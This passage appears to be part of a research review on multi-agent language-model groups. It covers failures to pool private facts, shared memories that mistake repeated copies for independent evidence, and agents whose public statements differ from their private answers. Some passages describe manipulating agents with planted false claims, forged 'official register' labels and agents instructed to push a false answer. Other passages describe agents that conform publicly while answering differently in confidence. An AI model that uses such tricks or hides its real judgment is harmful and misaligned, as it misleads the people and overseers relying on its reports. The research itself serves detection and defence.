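1. In each of two exchange rounds, every agent shares one or two facts that matter for the decision and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong.
2. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and what remains uncertain.
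3. The agents vote.

Suppose the group in the evacuation task is leaning towards East Town. Agent 4 now has to give a reason against it, and the fire is an obvious one. Agent 3 can then explain that the truck was on its way to the tunnel.

The table compares the protocol with ordinary discussion on the same 18 tasks. The last column gives each model's average over all 65 tasks. For GPT-4.1, this average combines its scores in groups of three and four.

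| Model | Ordinary discussion, 18 tasks | Protocol, 18 tasks | Ordinary discussion, 65 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.7% | 80.0% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.3% | 72.7% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.3% | 74.3% | 39.4% |

The protocol clearly helps, but the comparison on 18 tasks probably overstates how much. In ordinary discussion, all three models did far worse on those tasks than on the full set. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this, since 15 of the 18 tasks were a random sample, and the discussions may have differed in some other way, such as length. Measured against ordinary discussion on the full set, the gains are about 46, 18 and 35 points.

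Asking every agent for an objection also seems safer than appointing a dissenter. When Li and colleagues told one agent in four to argue against the others, GPT-4.1's accuracy on three tasks rose from 23.3 to 49.2 percent, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 88.9 to 30.6 percent.

In *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), software directs the conversation. After each message, every agent reports how likely it thinks each option is. If the group is confident but has heard little new evidence, the software prompts the agent that disagrees most to challenge the leading answer. If messages have become repetitive, it prompts the agent that has spoken least to share a relevant fact that nobody has mentioned. When fixed rules chose these prompts, accuracy on HiddenBench averaged 84.3 percent across 15 models, compared with 28.5 percent when the agents just took turns.

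This was higher than the 73.1 percent that agents reached when they had all the facts but did not discuss them. Some models apparently use evidence better when it arrives piece by piece. Babu and colleagues also removed one type of request at a time, and accuracy fell most when they removed requests that ask quiet agents for facts. However, the software reveals that some facts are still unshared, while the protocol of Li and colleagues does not.

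### Screening by GPT-4.1

GPT-4.1 wrote most of HiddenBench's tasks, and tasks were kept only if GPT-4.1 could solve them when given all the facts. The set could therefore suit some models better than others, since another model may interpret the same clues differently and do worse. Comparing each model's group score with its own score when given all the facts corrects for much of this.

GPT-4.1 may be at a disadvantage in another respect, because the screen kept only tasks whose shared facts mislead it. A model less misled by those facts would start closer to the answer. But the tasks misled all 15 models that Li and colleagues tested, none of which was right more than 21.7 percent of the time before discussion. The screen also did not depend on how discussions went, so it did not select tasks on which GPT-4.1's groups fail to share facts.

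The screen probably doesn't explain Gemini's lead either. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 88.9 percent and GPT-4.1 scored 23.3 percent on three tasks, apparently the hand-made ones, which did not go through the automatic screen. Still, three tasks are few, and screening one set of candidates with several models would be a more convincing test of whether the screen changes the ranking.

Babu and colleagues' results for other model families also suggest that the problem isn't specific to GPT-4.1. The table gives accuracy on the 65 tasks for five of the models they tested.

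| Model | Own facts, before discussion | After taking turns | All facts, no discussion | With directed requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6% | 43.6% | 86.2% | 92.8% |
| Mistral 24B | 7.2% | 46.7% | 90.8% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.2% | 29.2% | 86.2% | 92.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.2% | 38.4% | 90.7% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7.7% | 43.1% | 95.4% | 100% |

### Newer models and other tasks

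The two DeepSeek models, both from 2026, lost about as much from having to pool their facts as the older models did. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) found the same with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, run without extended reasoning. Its groups voted for the right answer in 24.6 percent of HiddenBench discussions, although the model was right 89.7 percent of the time when it had every fact. The agents stated only 1.7 percent of their private facts in full, according to a text-matching count that missed facts they had paraphrased.

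A separate copy of the model then read each full discussion and chose an answer. It was right 25.6 percent of the time, compared with 35.9 percent when it saw only the task and the options. Reading the discussions lowered its accuracy because they mostly repeated facts that favored a wrong answer.

Newer models can do better when the setup prompts them to share. Mansuri and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on HiddenBench. They told each agent that the others had private information, and let agents add facts to a common list. Discussion brought large gains under these conditions, but only small ones on two other sets of questions, one about medical diagnoses and one about chains of linked facts.

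The problem also appears in more realistic tasks. Park and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on tasks based on contracts, company filings, medical papers and software code. For each task, they identified a minimal set of facts that an agent needs to make the right decision. Splitting these facts across a team, rather than giving them all to one agent, lowered the success rate by an average of 22.9 points. The success rate fell by another 19.9 points when team members had to find their facts in the source documents. These tasks also have a screening problem, because Park and colleagues kept only those that GPT-5.5 could solve at least once with all the key facts.

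The loss from spreading the facts was less than half as large as in HiddenBench. Two likely reasons are that a coordinator asked the agents for contributions and that the tasks weren't designed around misleading shared facts. None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026.

A system could also exploit the fact that the private facts in HiddenBench always help. When Imel and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 7B only the private facts, it was right 91.3 percent of the time, compared with 5.6 percent when it had only the shared facts. A system that trusted whatever the fewest agents knew would therefore score very well on this benchmark.

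To test that rule, Imel and colleagues wrote 60 new decisions and varied which facts were private without changing their wording. They then kept only some of the facts for the final decision. Keeping the rarest facts gave at least 90 percent accuracy when the private facts supported the right answer and the shared ones were misleading. Accuracy fell to between 18 and 40 percent when the shared facts supported the right answer and the private ones were misleading. Averaged over all the arrangements, Qwen2.5 7B scored 64.0 percent with the rarest facts and 64.5 percent with a random selection.

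## Repeated claims mistaken for independent evidence

A group of agents can accept a false claim because many entries in its shared memory repeat it, even if all of them come from one source. For example, an agent may read the claim and write it back to the memory in its own words. The next agent to search finds two entries that support the claim and may take them for two pieces of evidence. If that agent also records its conclusion, the next reader finds three. Counting these copies of one source as separate evidence produces a false majority, in which the claim appears to have more support than it does.

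### Five entries from two sources

Suppose the shop's notebook contains five entries about the database machine:

1. The database agent copies yesterday's alarm: "Disk full."
2. The web agent reads this and writes: "No disk space, which explains the timeouts."
3. The database agent reads the web agent's entry and writes: "Web agent confirms that the disk is full."
4. A cleanup routine summarises the first three entries: "Team finding: full disk."
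5. The deployment agent, which has not opened the notebook, measures the disk and writes: "Disk 40 percent full."

Suppose also that the odds of a full disk start at 1 to 1, and that each source multiplies the odds by 3 in favour of what it reports. An agent that treats every entry as a source multiplies by 3 four times and divides by 3 once:

$$\frac{3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3}{3} = 27$$

An agent that counts every entry as separate evidence puts the odds of a full disk at 27 to 1, a probability of 96 percent. But the first four entries all come from one alarm, so the correct calculation is $3/3 = 1$. The odds are still 1 to 1, and the agents should measure the disk again. If a second independent measurement also found free space, the correct odds would fall to 1 to 3, while the agent that counts entries would put them at 9 to 1.

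This calculation assumes that the copies add nothing. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, gives a general condition for this. Let $\Theta$ be the true state of the world, $R$ the reports a system already has and $Z$ a new report. The new report adds nothing if

$$I(\Theta; Z \mid R) = 0$$

which means that anyone who knows $R$ learns nothing more about $\Theta$ from $Z$, however different its wording.

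Several reports on one source can be worth more than one report, because one agent may notice a detail that another missed. Suppose $m$ reports have errors of equal size, and the correlation between any two errors is $\rho$. In the simplest statistical model, they are worth $m/(1 + \rho(m-1))$ independent reports. If $\rho$ is 1, four reports are worth one. If $\rho$ is 0.7, four are worth about 1.3, and more reports can't raise the total above 1.43.

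Bara tested the effect of treating reports from the same source as independent. In more than 20,000 calls, a language model reported on invented documents, and a program combined the reports into a range for the true value. With one report, the range contained the true value 94 percent of the time. With 32 reports on the same source, it did only 26 percent of the time, because each added report narrowed the range without bringing it much closer to the true value. Spreading a fixed number of reports over 16 sources removed the problem.

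### How models respond to copies

Language models also give extra weight to repeated text. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models pairs of tables with conflicting facts about invented people, places and products. When one table came from a government agency and the other from a social media user, the models tended to side with the agency. When the user's table appeared twice, all 13 models sided with the user, although the source was the same both times.

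This repetition shifted the models' preferences by 30 percentage points on average. Attributing the two copies to two different users had a similar effect (34 points), but naming both users above a single table shifted preferences by only 6 points. The models therefore responded much more to the repeated text than to the number of sources. Telling them to ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preference. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and had to answer without reasoning first, so newer ones may do better.

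Even the way a text is divided into records can affect how much weight a model gives it. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four small models the same 160 words from one source, either as one record or as four. Splitting the text increased its influence on the models' answers by 10 to 33 percentage points. Conversely, merging passages from four separate sources into one record reduced their influence by 9 to 32 points.

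Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, tested the whole loop of storage, retrieval and restatement with one agent, four memory systems and 190 questions. They planted an old answer in the agent's memory and compared three histories. In the first, the system stored the answer once. In the second, it also retrieved the answer six times. In the third, it also wrote a restatement back to memory after each retrieval. They then added a verified correction to all three.

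With the first two histories, the agent never gave the old answer after the correction, and its accuracy was 98 percent. With the restatements, it gave the old answer 20–23 percent of the time, and its accuracy fell to 64–68 percent. The restatements displaced the correction in the search results. They were still as prominent after thirty more searches in which the agent wrote nothing.

### Estimating the number of sources

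An agent that finds the five entries in the notebook can try to work out how many sources they came from. *Beyond Memory Majority* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called Correlation-Aware Memory Arbitration (CAMA). Because the copies may not be labelled, a neural network uses the question, the text of all the entries and any recorded links between them to assign each entry to one or more of up to six possible sources. The weight $z_{ij}$ is the share of entry $i$ assigned to source $j$, and each entry's weights add up to 1.

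Entries from one source can be redundant for one question and complementary for another. For example, two notes on the same database log may both record that connections ran out, while only one gives the time.

CAMA then measures how strongly each source is present. This presence, $e_j$, is the largest weight that any single entry gives to source $j$, so further copies don't increase it. The effective number of sources is

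$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j p_j^2}, \qquad p_j = \frac{e_j}{\sum_k e_k}$$

If the network assigns the first four notebook entries entirely to the alarm and the fifth entirely to the measurement, both sources have a presence of 1. Each then has a share $p_j$ of one half, and the effective number is $1/(0.25 + 0.25) = 2$. If the network were less certain and assigned 30 percent of the web agent's entry to a third source, the presences would be 1, 1 and 0.3, and the effective number would be about 2.5.

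This number shows how much independent evidence there is, but not which side it supports. For that, CAMA scores each entry's support for a hypothesis $h$ on a scale from −1 to 1, and averages the scores $s_i(h)$ within each source:

$$\beta_j(h) = \frac{\sum_i z_{ij}\, s_i(h)}{\sum_i z_{ij}}$$

For the hypothesis that the disk is full, the four copies score 1 each, so the alarm's average is 1. The measurement scores −1. If both sources are equally reliable, the total is 0, the same tie as in the odds calculation. Adding up the entries' scores without averaging would have given 3. CAMA can break the tie with a learned reliability weight, which depends on whether an entry records a direct observation, how reliable its author has been and what type of source it came from.

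If the evidence is too thin or the answer too uncertain, CAMA can take up to three further steps before it decides. It can search again in different words, which might turn up a note about free disk space. It can also follow a recorded link from an entry to its parent, which might show that the "team finding" came from yesterday's alarm. Lin and colleagues trained the system to choose these steps by rewarding right answers, penalising wrong ones and deducting a little from the reward for each search.

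The tests of CAMA used three existing sets of questions about long-term memory, with paraphrased or summarised copies of some entries added, along with new entries from separate sources. On one set, MemoryAgentBench, CAMA scored 67.3 percent overall with DeepSeek V4 Flash, compared with 51.8 percent for majority voting. The closest competing method was MADAM-RAG, which has several agents weigh conflicting documents. Its listed score is 63.4 percent, though its two component scores average 62.0. The table gives MemoryAgentBench results for questions that test the effect of copies.

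| Method | Right when copies of a wrong claim outnumber the evidence for the right one | Answer changes when copies are added | Right when the first search missed evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 33.5% | 44.8% | 4.9% |
| MADAM-RAG | 60.7% | 15.3% | 14.1% |
| CAMA without grouping by source | 48.2% | 32.7% | 28.9% |
| CAMA without links to guide the grouping | 63.4% | 13.8% | 34.2% |
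| CAMA | 71.2% | 7.8% | 36.2% |

Grouping entries by source accounts for much of CAMA's resistance to copies, and recorded links improve the grouping. But CAMA's lead over other methods may be smaller in practice. Lin and colleagues made all the copies by paraphrasing or summarizing, recorded where each one came from, and trained CAMA on examples from the same question sets. Copies in a memory store in real use may differ more from their originals and often have no recorded link to them.

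A simpler approach reduces the weight of agents that often agree. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) tests a version in which an agent that usually gives the same answers as three others counts as a quarter of a vote, so the four together count as one. This method doesn't require knowing which answers are right. A version based only on shared errors failed because it had to identify errors using the group's consensus, which the copies had already distorted. But the simpler approach would also reduce the weight of agents that often agree because they are all accurate.

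### Deciding what enters the store

CAMA works on entries already in the store. A developer can also try to keep false claims out with an admission rule, which determines whether an agent's claim may enter. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents the Correlated Promotion Benchmark for comparing such rules. In the benchmark's main part, six agents work for six rounds with a shared store, and the software logs everything they write and retrieve.

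The researchers decided in advance which documents each agent would receive, which were true and which were copies of others. In one scenario, one agent reads in round 2 that a county board has appointed Petra Kyle as its head, while another reads that the board has appointed Maro Dain. In round 4, an official register confirms Kyle's appointment. The agents propose claims for the store and name the documents and stored beliefs that each claim relies on. The rule then determines whether to admit the claim, request more evidence, keep the claim private or abstain. Finally, the reader, which runs on the same model as the agents, answers a question using only the store.

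Li, Wang and colleagues ran 100 such configurations with one model from each of four families (Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5). When the store contained one false belief and no true one, the reader repeated the false belief in 97 to 99 percent of tests, depending on the model. Because the models were instructed to use only the store, this result shows how much can depend on the decision to admit a claim to it, not that the models accept false claims too easily.

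The reader did better when the store also held a competing true belief. With one belief of each kind, it gave only the false answer in 15 percent of 160 tests and both answers in another 29 percent. Results varied widely between model families, with Qwen's reader mentioning the false answer in 60 percent of its tests and Claude's in 16 percent.

The table shows how the main admission rules performed. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest of the four families.

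| Admission rule | False claims admitted | True claims admitted | Reader gives the false answer | Reader gives the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 100% | 100% | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Majority of cited sources | 11–100% | 10–96% | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| A language model judges each claim | 33–100% | 32–100% | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Two sources left after collapsing duplicates | 12–31% | 5–13% | 11–18% | 17% |
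| Authoritative source and no contradiction | 12–16% | 13–48% | 6–9% | 58–65% |

One rule for preventing false majorities merges sources with nearly identical text and admits a claim only if at least two sources remain. In every family, it rejected a larger share of true claims than of false ones, and the reader could rarely answer.

The comparison depends partly on the mix of scenarios. In the 60 basic configurations, the rule admitted no claims, true or false, probably because agents usually cited only the document they had received. All the claims it admitted came from 40 special configurations in which one agent received two documents. Twenty of these paired a false claim with a reworded version, which the rule often failed to identify as a copy, and only ten paired a true claim with an independent second source. A different mix could have reversed the order, but the rule would still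 have rejected every true claim with one source.

Requiring an authoritative source worked best. Under this rule, the reader gave false answers in 6 to 9 percent of configurations, compared with 22 to 47 percent under the other rules that, according to the paper, still let it answer. With Claude Opus 5 as judge, the rate was slightly lower than that range, at 19 percent, but the reader gave the true answer only 40 percent of the time. The authoritative-source rule depends on the scenario supplying an authoritative document. The reader gave the true answer in 90 percent of scenarios where such a document confirmed the truth, but in none of the scenarios that combined a background fact with a later document.

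Two existing tools did little to keep false claims out. Mem0, a memory system that merges similar entries, absorbed 86 percent of the claims Llama's agents added, but the store contained a false belief about as often as before. A-MemGuard's consistency check accepted most false claims because the documents that agents cited supported them. It rejected 18 percent of the false claims from Llama's agents and at most 1 percent of those from the other model families.

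### Reworded copies and false authority

The special configurations show what each rule relies on. The table shows how often an agent gave the false answer after receiving a false document and a copy that was identical, reworded, or reworded and labelled as an official register.

| Admission rule | Identical copy | Reworded copy | Reworded copy labelled authoritative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 95% | 85% | 85% |
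| A language model judges each claim | 63% | 67% | 73% |
| Two sources left after collapsing duplicates | 0% | 68% | 75% |
| Authoritative source and no contradiction | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Two sources after comparing meanings | 0% | 10% | 15% |
| Two sources, with copies known in advance | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most reworded copies got past the rule that collapses duplicates, because it compares only wording. The source-type rule kept out copies labelled as web text but let most of them in once the label changed, because it doesn't check whether a document is a copy. In a deployed system, a document could be mislabelled by mistake or by an attacker.

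The last two rows come from diagnostic tests with only Qwen and Claude, with ten configurations per model family for each kind of copy. Comparing meanings caught most reworded copies. The last rule used the researchers' own list of copies, which no working system would have. It never admitted a false claim because of a copy, but it rejected every true claim whose second source was a copy. When two independent documents supported the same false claim, it admitted that claim in 95 percent of configurations, because a list of copies can't show whether an independent source is right.

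Li, Wang and colleagues also tested how much harm the loop itself does. They admitted every claim but stopped agents from reading the store. Claude's agents then proposed 2.2 claims per configuration instead of 8.3, so most of their earlier claims had resulted from reading one another's entries. But the number of false entries only fell from 28 to 27. The agents already had the false claims from their documents, and the loop had added agreement with them. The experiment doesn't show what effect this agreement would have under a rule that counts supporters.

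In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents could search a simulated web and published an article supporting any invented claim they accepted. Up to 96 percent of the agents not instructed to promote a claim accepted it, and acceptance barely fell after the agents promoting it stopped posting. But acceptance was also high when the persuaded agents published nothing.

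The loop did much more damage in the *Memory Echo* experiment, where the restatements crowded out a correction. Copies may therefore matter little while nothing contradicts a claim, because one entry is enough to convince a reader, but matter more when contrary evidence arrives. The Correlated Promotion Benchmark showed a similar pattern. When a true belief appeared beside one false belief, the reader gave only the false answer in 15 percent of tests. With three or more false beliefs, that rose to 42 percent, though only 24 tests had that many.

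### Recording where claims come from

The text of two entries can't always show whether they are independent. If two entries both read "disk full", two agents may have measured the disk, or one may have copied the other. Bara proves that no method using only the reports can tell these cases apart in general. In one of Bara's experiments, the number of groups found by a duplicate detector changed by 1.4 on average when the reports were changed to look more or less similar, but by only 0.04 when the true number of sources changed fourfold.

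A record of source lineage supplies the missing information by linking each claim to the observation or document it came from. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) treats two claims as independent only if each has at least one accepted original source and they share none. By this definition, the first four notebook entries can't confirm one another, because they all trace back to the alarm. The deployment agent's measurement has a separate origin. Agents running on the same model may still misread separate sources in the same way, and a lineage record doesn't reveal such shared errors.

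Lineage also helps with corrections. If someone finds that the alarm is out of date, the links lead to all four entries that depend on it. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) recommends recording which evidence supports a conclusion and which connections an agent added itself. In its experiments, agents that shared a feed accepted rumours more than half the time, even when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their reports.

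Even when a system has a record of which entries share a source, it still needs to use that information sensibly. In *Memory Echo*, Li, Yao and colleagues gave the agent only one entry from each source and prioritized verified corrections. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, this raised accuracy from 82.5 to 92.0 percent. In a separate test where the correction was missing or unreliable, it lowered accuracy from 37.8 to 21.2 percent, because the system withheld old entries with nothing better to replace them. The benchmark supplied the source of every entry, which a system in real use would have to find out.

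Asking agents to declare their sources is not enough to identify repeated claims. In the Correlated Promotion Benchmark, agents were instructed to name any stored belief that a claim relied on. Qwen's agents named none for any of the 78 claims they made in the basic configurations, and most of the false claims from Llama's agents were restatements that cited nothing. An admission rule that relied on these declarations would treat many copies as original observations.

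A claim can be true even if the link to its source is missing. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) examined stored memories whose citations did not support them, and found support for nearly 60 percent of them elsewhere in the agent's earlier history. A rule that rejected every poorly cited claim would therefore discard many well-founded ones.

When agents declare their sources, they tend to leave some out. Software can instead log what an agent retrieved before it wrote an entry, but these logs tend to include too many links because an agent doesn't use everything it reads. If the deployment agent had opened the notebook before measuring the disk, the log would include the alarm, and a strict rule would count its measurement as another copy.

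*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) uses a language model to estimate how strongly each retrieved memory entry influenced a new one. It was designed to stop planted instructions from triggering sensitive actions, and its protection holds only while the estimated influence along a chain of entries stays above a set threshold. If the model underestimates one link, the system can lose track of where later entries came from.

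Lineage stored as ordinary text can also be forged. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claim's stated source changes how much weight models give it, even if nothing confirms that the source is real. Anyone who can edit the text can therefore add "from the official register" to a claim and have models weigh it as if it came from there. Ouyang and Hou's system cryptographically signs every entry to guard against this. The signature can show who wrote an entry such as "disk full", but not whether the writer had checked the disk.

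## When what agents say differs from what they answer in private

Even a signed entry in the shop's notebook doesn't show whether the agent that wrote it would give the same answer in a separate call that no other agent sees. An agent may repeat what the others seem to think but answer differently in private, or it may adopt their answer in private without writing it down.

### Compliance and acceptance

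Social psychologists distinguish public compliance, where a person outwardly goes along with a group, from private acceptance, where the person's own view changes. *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on people as finding that majorities mostly produce compliance, while minorities change private judgments more than public behaviour.

An experimenter needs both an agent's public statement and its private answer to tell compliance from acceptance. Suppose agents blame the disk in most of the notebook entries, but the deployment agent initially blamed the new release.

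| Its private answer now | It writes "disk full" | It does not write "disk full" |
|---|---|---|
| New release | Compliance | Dissent, open or silent |
| Disk full | Open acceptance | Hidden acceptance |

Compliance can lead to pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject a view but go along with it because each wrongly thinks the others hold it. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) cites research on college students who overestimated how comfortable their peers were with alcohol, which kept a drinking culture going despite widespread private discomfort. Similarly, all three of the shop's agents could privately blame the release but write notes about the disk, because each assumes the others' notes reflect what they think. To detect this, an experimenter also has to ask each agent what it thinks the others would answer in private.

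### Public agreement under social pressure

Early evidence of compliance came from GPT-3.5-Turbo agents that played people from different countries. In *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) asked five agents a survey question in private, had them debate it, and then asked them again in private. Of the agents that began as the only dissenter, 46 percent changed their private answer, usually to the group's. The rest kept their original answer, though many had voiced a different one in the debate.

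Much of this inconsistency probably had a cause other than peer pressure. These steadfast dissenters voiced a different view about half the time according to the paper's text, but 73 percent of the time according to its table. The table gives an even higher figure, 84 percent, for agents that kept their answer in groups that agreed from the start, and those agents had no opposing majority to give in to.

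*What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026) isolated social pressure more carefully. Two agents on the same model spent five rounds discussing a decision, such as whether to promote an employee or submit a manuscript. Before each public message, the agent also wrote an off-the-record response. The prompt described this response as confidential, and neither agent saw it later. The agent had the same background and conversation in its context for the public message and the off-the-record response.

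In some runs, the prompt gave one agent a reason to please the other, such as a past favour or a future benefit. That agent's public and off-the-record decisions then differed in 39.9 percent of turns, compared with 2.8 percent without such a reason. When the extra background supported the agent's own position, the rate was 0.5 percent, so longer prompts don't explain the increase. The rate varied widely between models. When the pressure came from past events, it was 9 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 92 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

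Some agents said that pressure was why their public and private answers differed. In a promotion scenario, one agent went along with the committee in public, then said off the record that it had done so partly out of loyalty to its sponsor and that the evidence was insufficient.

YS tested for pluralistic ignorance in groups of 20 agents. In each of 100 scenarios, 16 agents were prompted to privately oppose a policy, such as a return to the office, and four to support it. The opponents were also told that others seemed to support the policy and were told to try to fit in. Across eight models, 64 to 94 percent of the opponents made neutral or supportive statements in the discussion. Without the remarks about others' support and fitting in, the range was 52 to 92 percent.

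These instructions therefore don't explain all of the conformity. But the prompt still assigned the agents a belief and called it private, which they may have taken as a reason to keep quiet. The measure also counts a neutral remark as conformity, so an agent could count as conforming without supporting the policy.

After the discussion, agents running on three models estimated what share of members privately opposed the policy. The true share was 80 percent, and the average estimates were 66 percent for GPT-4o-mini, 49 percent for GPT-4o and 42 percent for Kimi-K2.7. The Kimi average is doubtful because YS also reports that only 0.1 percent of the Kimi agents gave an estimate below half, and an average of 42 percent would then be impossible.

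If agents conform because they misjudge what others think, learning how many others privately disagree should encourage them to speak up. YS had one agent announce that an anonymous poll had found 80 percent opposition. Open opposition then rose by more than 30 percentage points in 36 percent of scenarios with Llama 3.3 70B and 25 percent with GPT-4o, but in none with Kimi. A vaguer remark, that several people had privately shared the speaker's concerns, produced a rise that large more often, in 47 percent of scenarios with Llama and 64 percent with GPT-4o. The agents couldn't check the poll and may have given it little weight.

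### Agreement suggested by scripted comments

*Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) studied decisions that have a correct answer. In each of 480 scenarios, four agents running on the same model had to choose whether to proceed with an action, block it, or defer it for review. In one scenario, a bank must decide on a $5 million transfer routed through newly created anonymous digital wallets. The correct decision is to defer. The benchmark also specifies a plausible wrong decision, called the phantom target, which in this case is to proceed.

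The agents made each decision under five conditions:

- **Private:** the agent sees only the case.
- **Observed public:** it also reads ambiguous comments attributed to other agents, such as that the client has supplied all the required documents. It makes a public decision and estimates what the others privately think.
- **Informed:** it reads the same comments and the private decisions that the other agents made earlier.
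- **Neutral:** it reads general remarks, such as that the decision should rest on the evidence.
- **Explicit vote:** it reads that a majority of the other agents supports the phantom target.

The ambiguous comments were scripted. None of the four agents had written them, and they stayed the same whatever the agents privately decided.

The private-public gap (PPG) is the drop in accuracy between the private and observed public conditions. The collective rationality failure rate (CRFR) is the share of scenarios in which at least three of the four agents are right in private but at most one is right in public:

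$$\text{PPG} = A_{\text{private}} - A_{\text{public}}$$

$$\text{CRFR} = \frac{\text{number of scenarios with } n_{\text{private}} \geq 3 \text{ and } n_{\text{public}} \leq 1}{\text{number of scenarios}}$$

Here $A$ is the share of all decisions that are right, and $n$ is the number of agents that are right in a scenario. A drop from four correct agents in private to two in public lowers accuracy by 50 points, as does a drop from three to one, but only the second counts as a collective failure.

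The last column of the table covers only agents that were right in private and wrong in public. It shows how many of them were right again once they saw the others' private decisions.

| Model | Right in private | Right in public | Collective failures | Right when informed | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 77.0% | 29.2% | 47.3% | 77.1% | 99.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 73.1% | 42.1% | 43.3% | 72.5% | 97.9% |
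| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 63.7% | 47.0% | 31.0% | 62.0% | 82.2% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 80.1% | 57.9% | 22.9% | 80.4% | 100.0% |
| Phi-4 | 76.0% | 59.3% | 17.1% | 75.3% | 97.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.3% | 62.2% | 16.5% | 78.1% | 91.4% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 77.6% | 61.2% | 15.4% | 78.2% | 94.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.8% | 59.8% | 13.5% | 56.1% | 62.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 78.7% | 66.0% | 9.8% | 78.7% | 88.8% |

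The comments lowered accuracy for every model, by up to 47.8 points for Qwen-2.5-7B. Seeing the private decisions restored most of the lost accuracy for eight of the nine models. However, most of these decisions were correct, so agents could improve by copying them, whether or not they had misjudged their peers.

Llama-3.1-8B was the exception, as it was less accurate when it was given the private decisions than when it was given only the ambiguous comments. It was also only 57.2 percent accurate after the neutral remarks, so any additional text may have lowered its accuracy.

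The experiment offers less support for pluralistic ignorance than the accuracy figures suggest. Agents misjudged what the others privately thought 56 to 77 percent of the time, but the prompt told them to judge only from the comments. Since the comments hinted at the phantom target, an agent could read them sensibly and still be wrong. Qwen-2.5-7B also had the most collective failures despite the lowest rate of misjudgment, and Gemini-3.5-Flash had relatively few failures despite the highest rate.

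The comments may also have persuaded agents. They discussed the case, as in the remark about the client's documents, while the neutral remarks contained no arguments. Gemini-2.5-Pro chose the phantom target in 6.5 percent of decisions after neutral remarks, 15.1 percent when told that a majority supported the target, and 19.4 percent after ambiguous comments. Sheshanarayana and colleagues acknowledge that their controls can't fully separate social influence from persuasion.

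The agents did not make a second private decision after reading only the comments, so the gap between private and public decisions does not distinguish agents that accepted the others' view from agents that only complied with it.

### A false answer that agents seldom voice

Huang and colleagues had ten agents on the same model discuss a factual question for 16 rounds, with each agent able to see the last five rounds. In some runs, one or three of the agents had instructions to keep arguing for a particular false answer, and the other agents had no warning. After every round, the software privately asked each of these other agents the question in a separate call. A language model judged the private answers and whether each public message endorsed, rejected, hedged on or ignored the false answer.

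The experiment covered six models and 143 questions. When no agent argued for the false answer, 0.6 percent of agents gave it in private at the end. When one agent argued for it, 44.8 percent of the others gave it in private, and when three agents did, the share was 60.5 percent.

Agents often gave the false answer in private without endorsing it in the discussion. A turn counts as exposed if an agent arguing for the false answer has already spoken. When three agents argued for it, the others gave the false answer privately in 51.6 percent of exposed turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7 percent.

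In one conversation, agents discussed where the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born. Three insisted on Orchies instead of the correct answer, Amsterdam. Another agent, Grace, answered "Orchies" in private before and after the second round, but in the discussion she only remarked on the disagreement and asked what explained it.

| Private answer | Endorses the false answer in public | Rejects it in public |
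|---|---|---|
| True | 2.3% | 61.9% |
| False | 34.3% | 7.4% |

In the remaining turns, agents mostly hedged or ignored the false answer. Agents that still gave the true answer in private almost never pretended to agree with the false one, but they left it unchallenged in more than a third of their turns. When agents privately gave the false answer, they hedged on it or ignored it in about 58 percent of turns.

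Some of this silence may be normal in conversation. Nobody required the agents to state an answer in the chat, and an agent has less reason to speak up when it agrees with a claim than when it disagrees. Grace's private answer doesn't appear in the transcript, but she may not have been hiding it.

The other agents provided little protection on average. When a single agent argued for the false answer, 39.3 percent of the other nine ended up giving it, compared with 45.6 percent of agents that faced the same opponent alone. The difference was not statistically significant, and it varied by model. Agents on GPT-OSS-120B gave the false answer less often in a group (45.9 percent) than alone (83.3 percent), while agents on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave it more often in a group (70.7 percent) than alone (46.7 percent).

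The false answer also spread among agents that weren't instructed to promote it. When none of their peers privately held it, 9 percent of unconvinced agents switched to it in the next round, compared with 66 percent when at least five peers did. This resembles the majority force in De Marzo and colleagues' experiments, but part of the increase may come from differences between the questions, because all agents may give up a correct answer more easily when the fact is obscure.

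Agents that started with the right answer sometimes ended with a false one when other agents argued against them. Two models, HY3 and GPT-OSS-120B, both started with the right answer on 85 percent of the facts in one set of questions. When three agents argued against them, HY3's agents ended with the false answer on 25 percent of those facts, and GPT-OSS-120B's agents did so on 80 percent.

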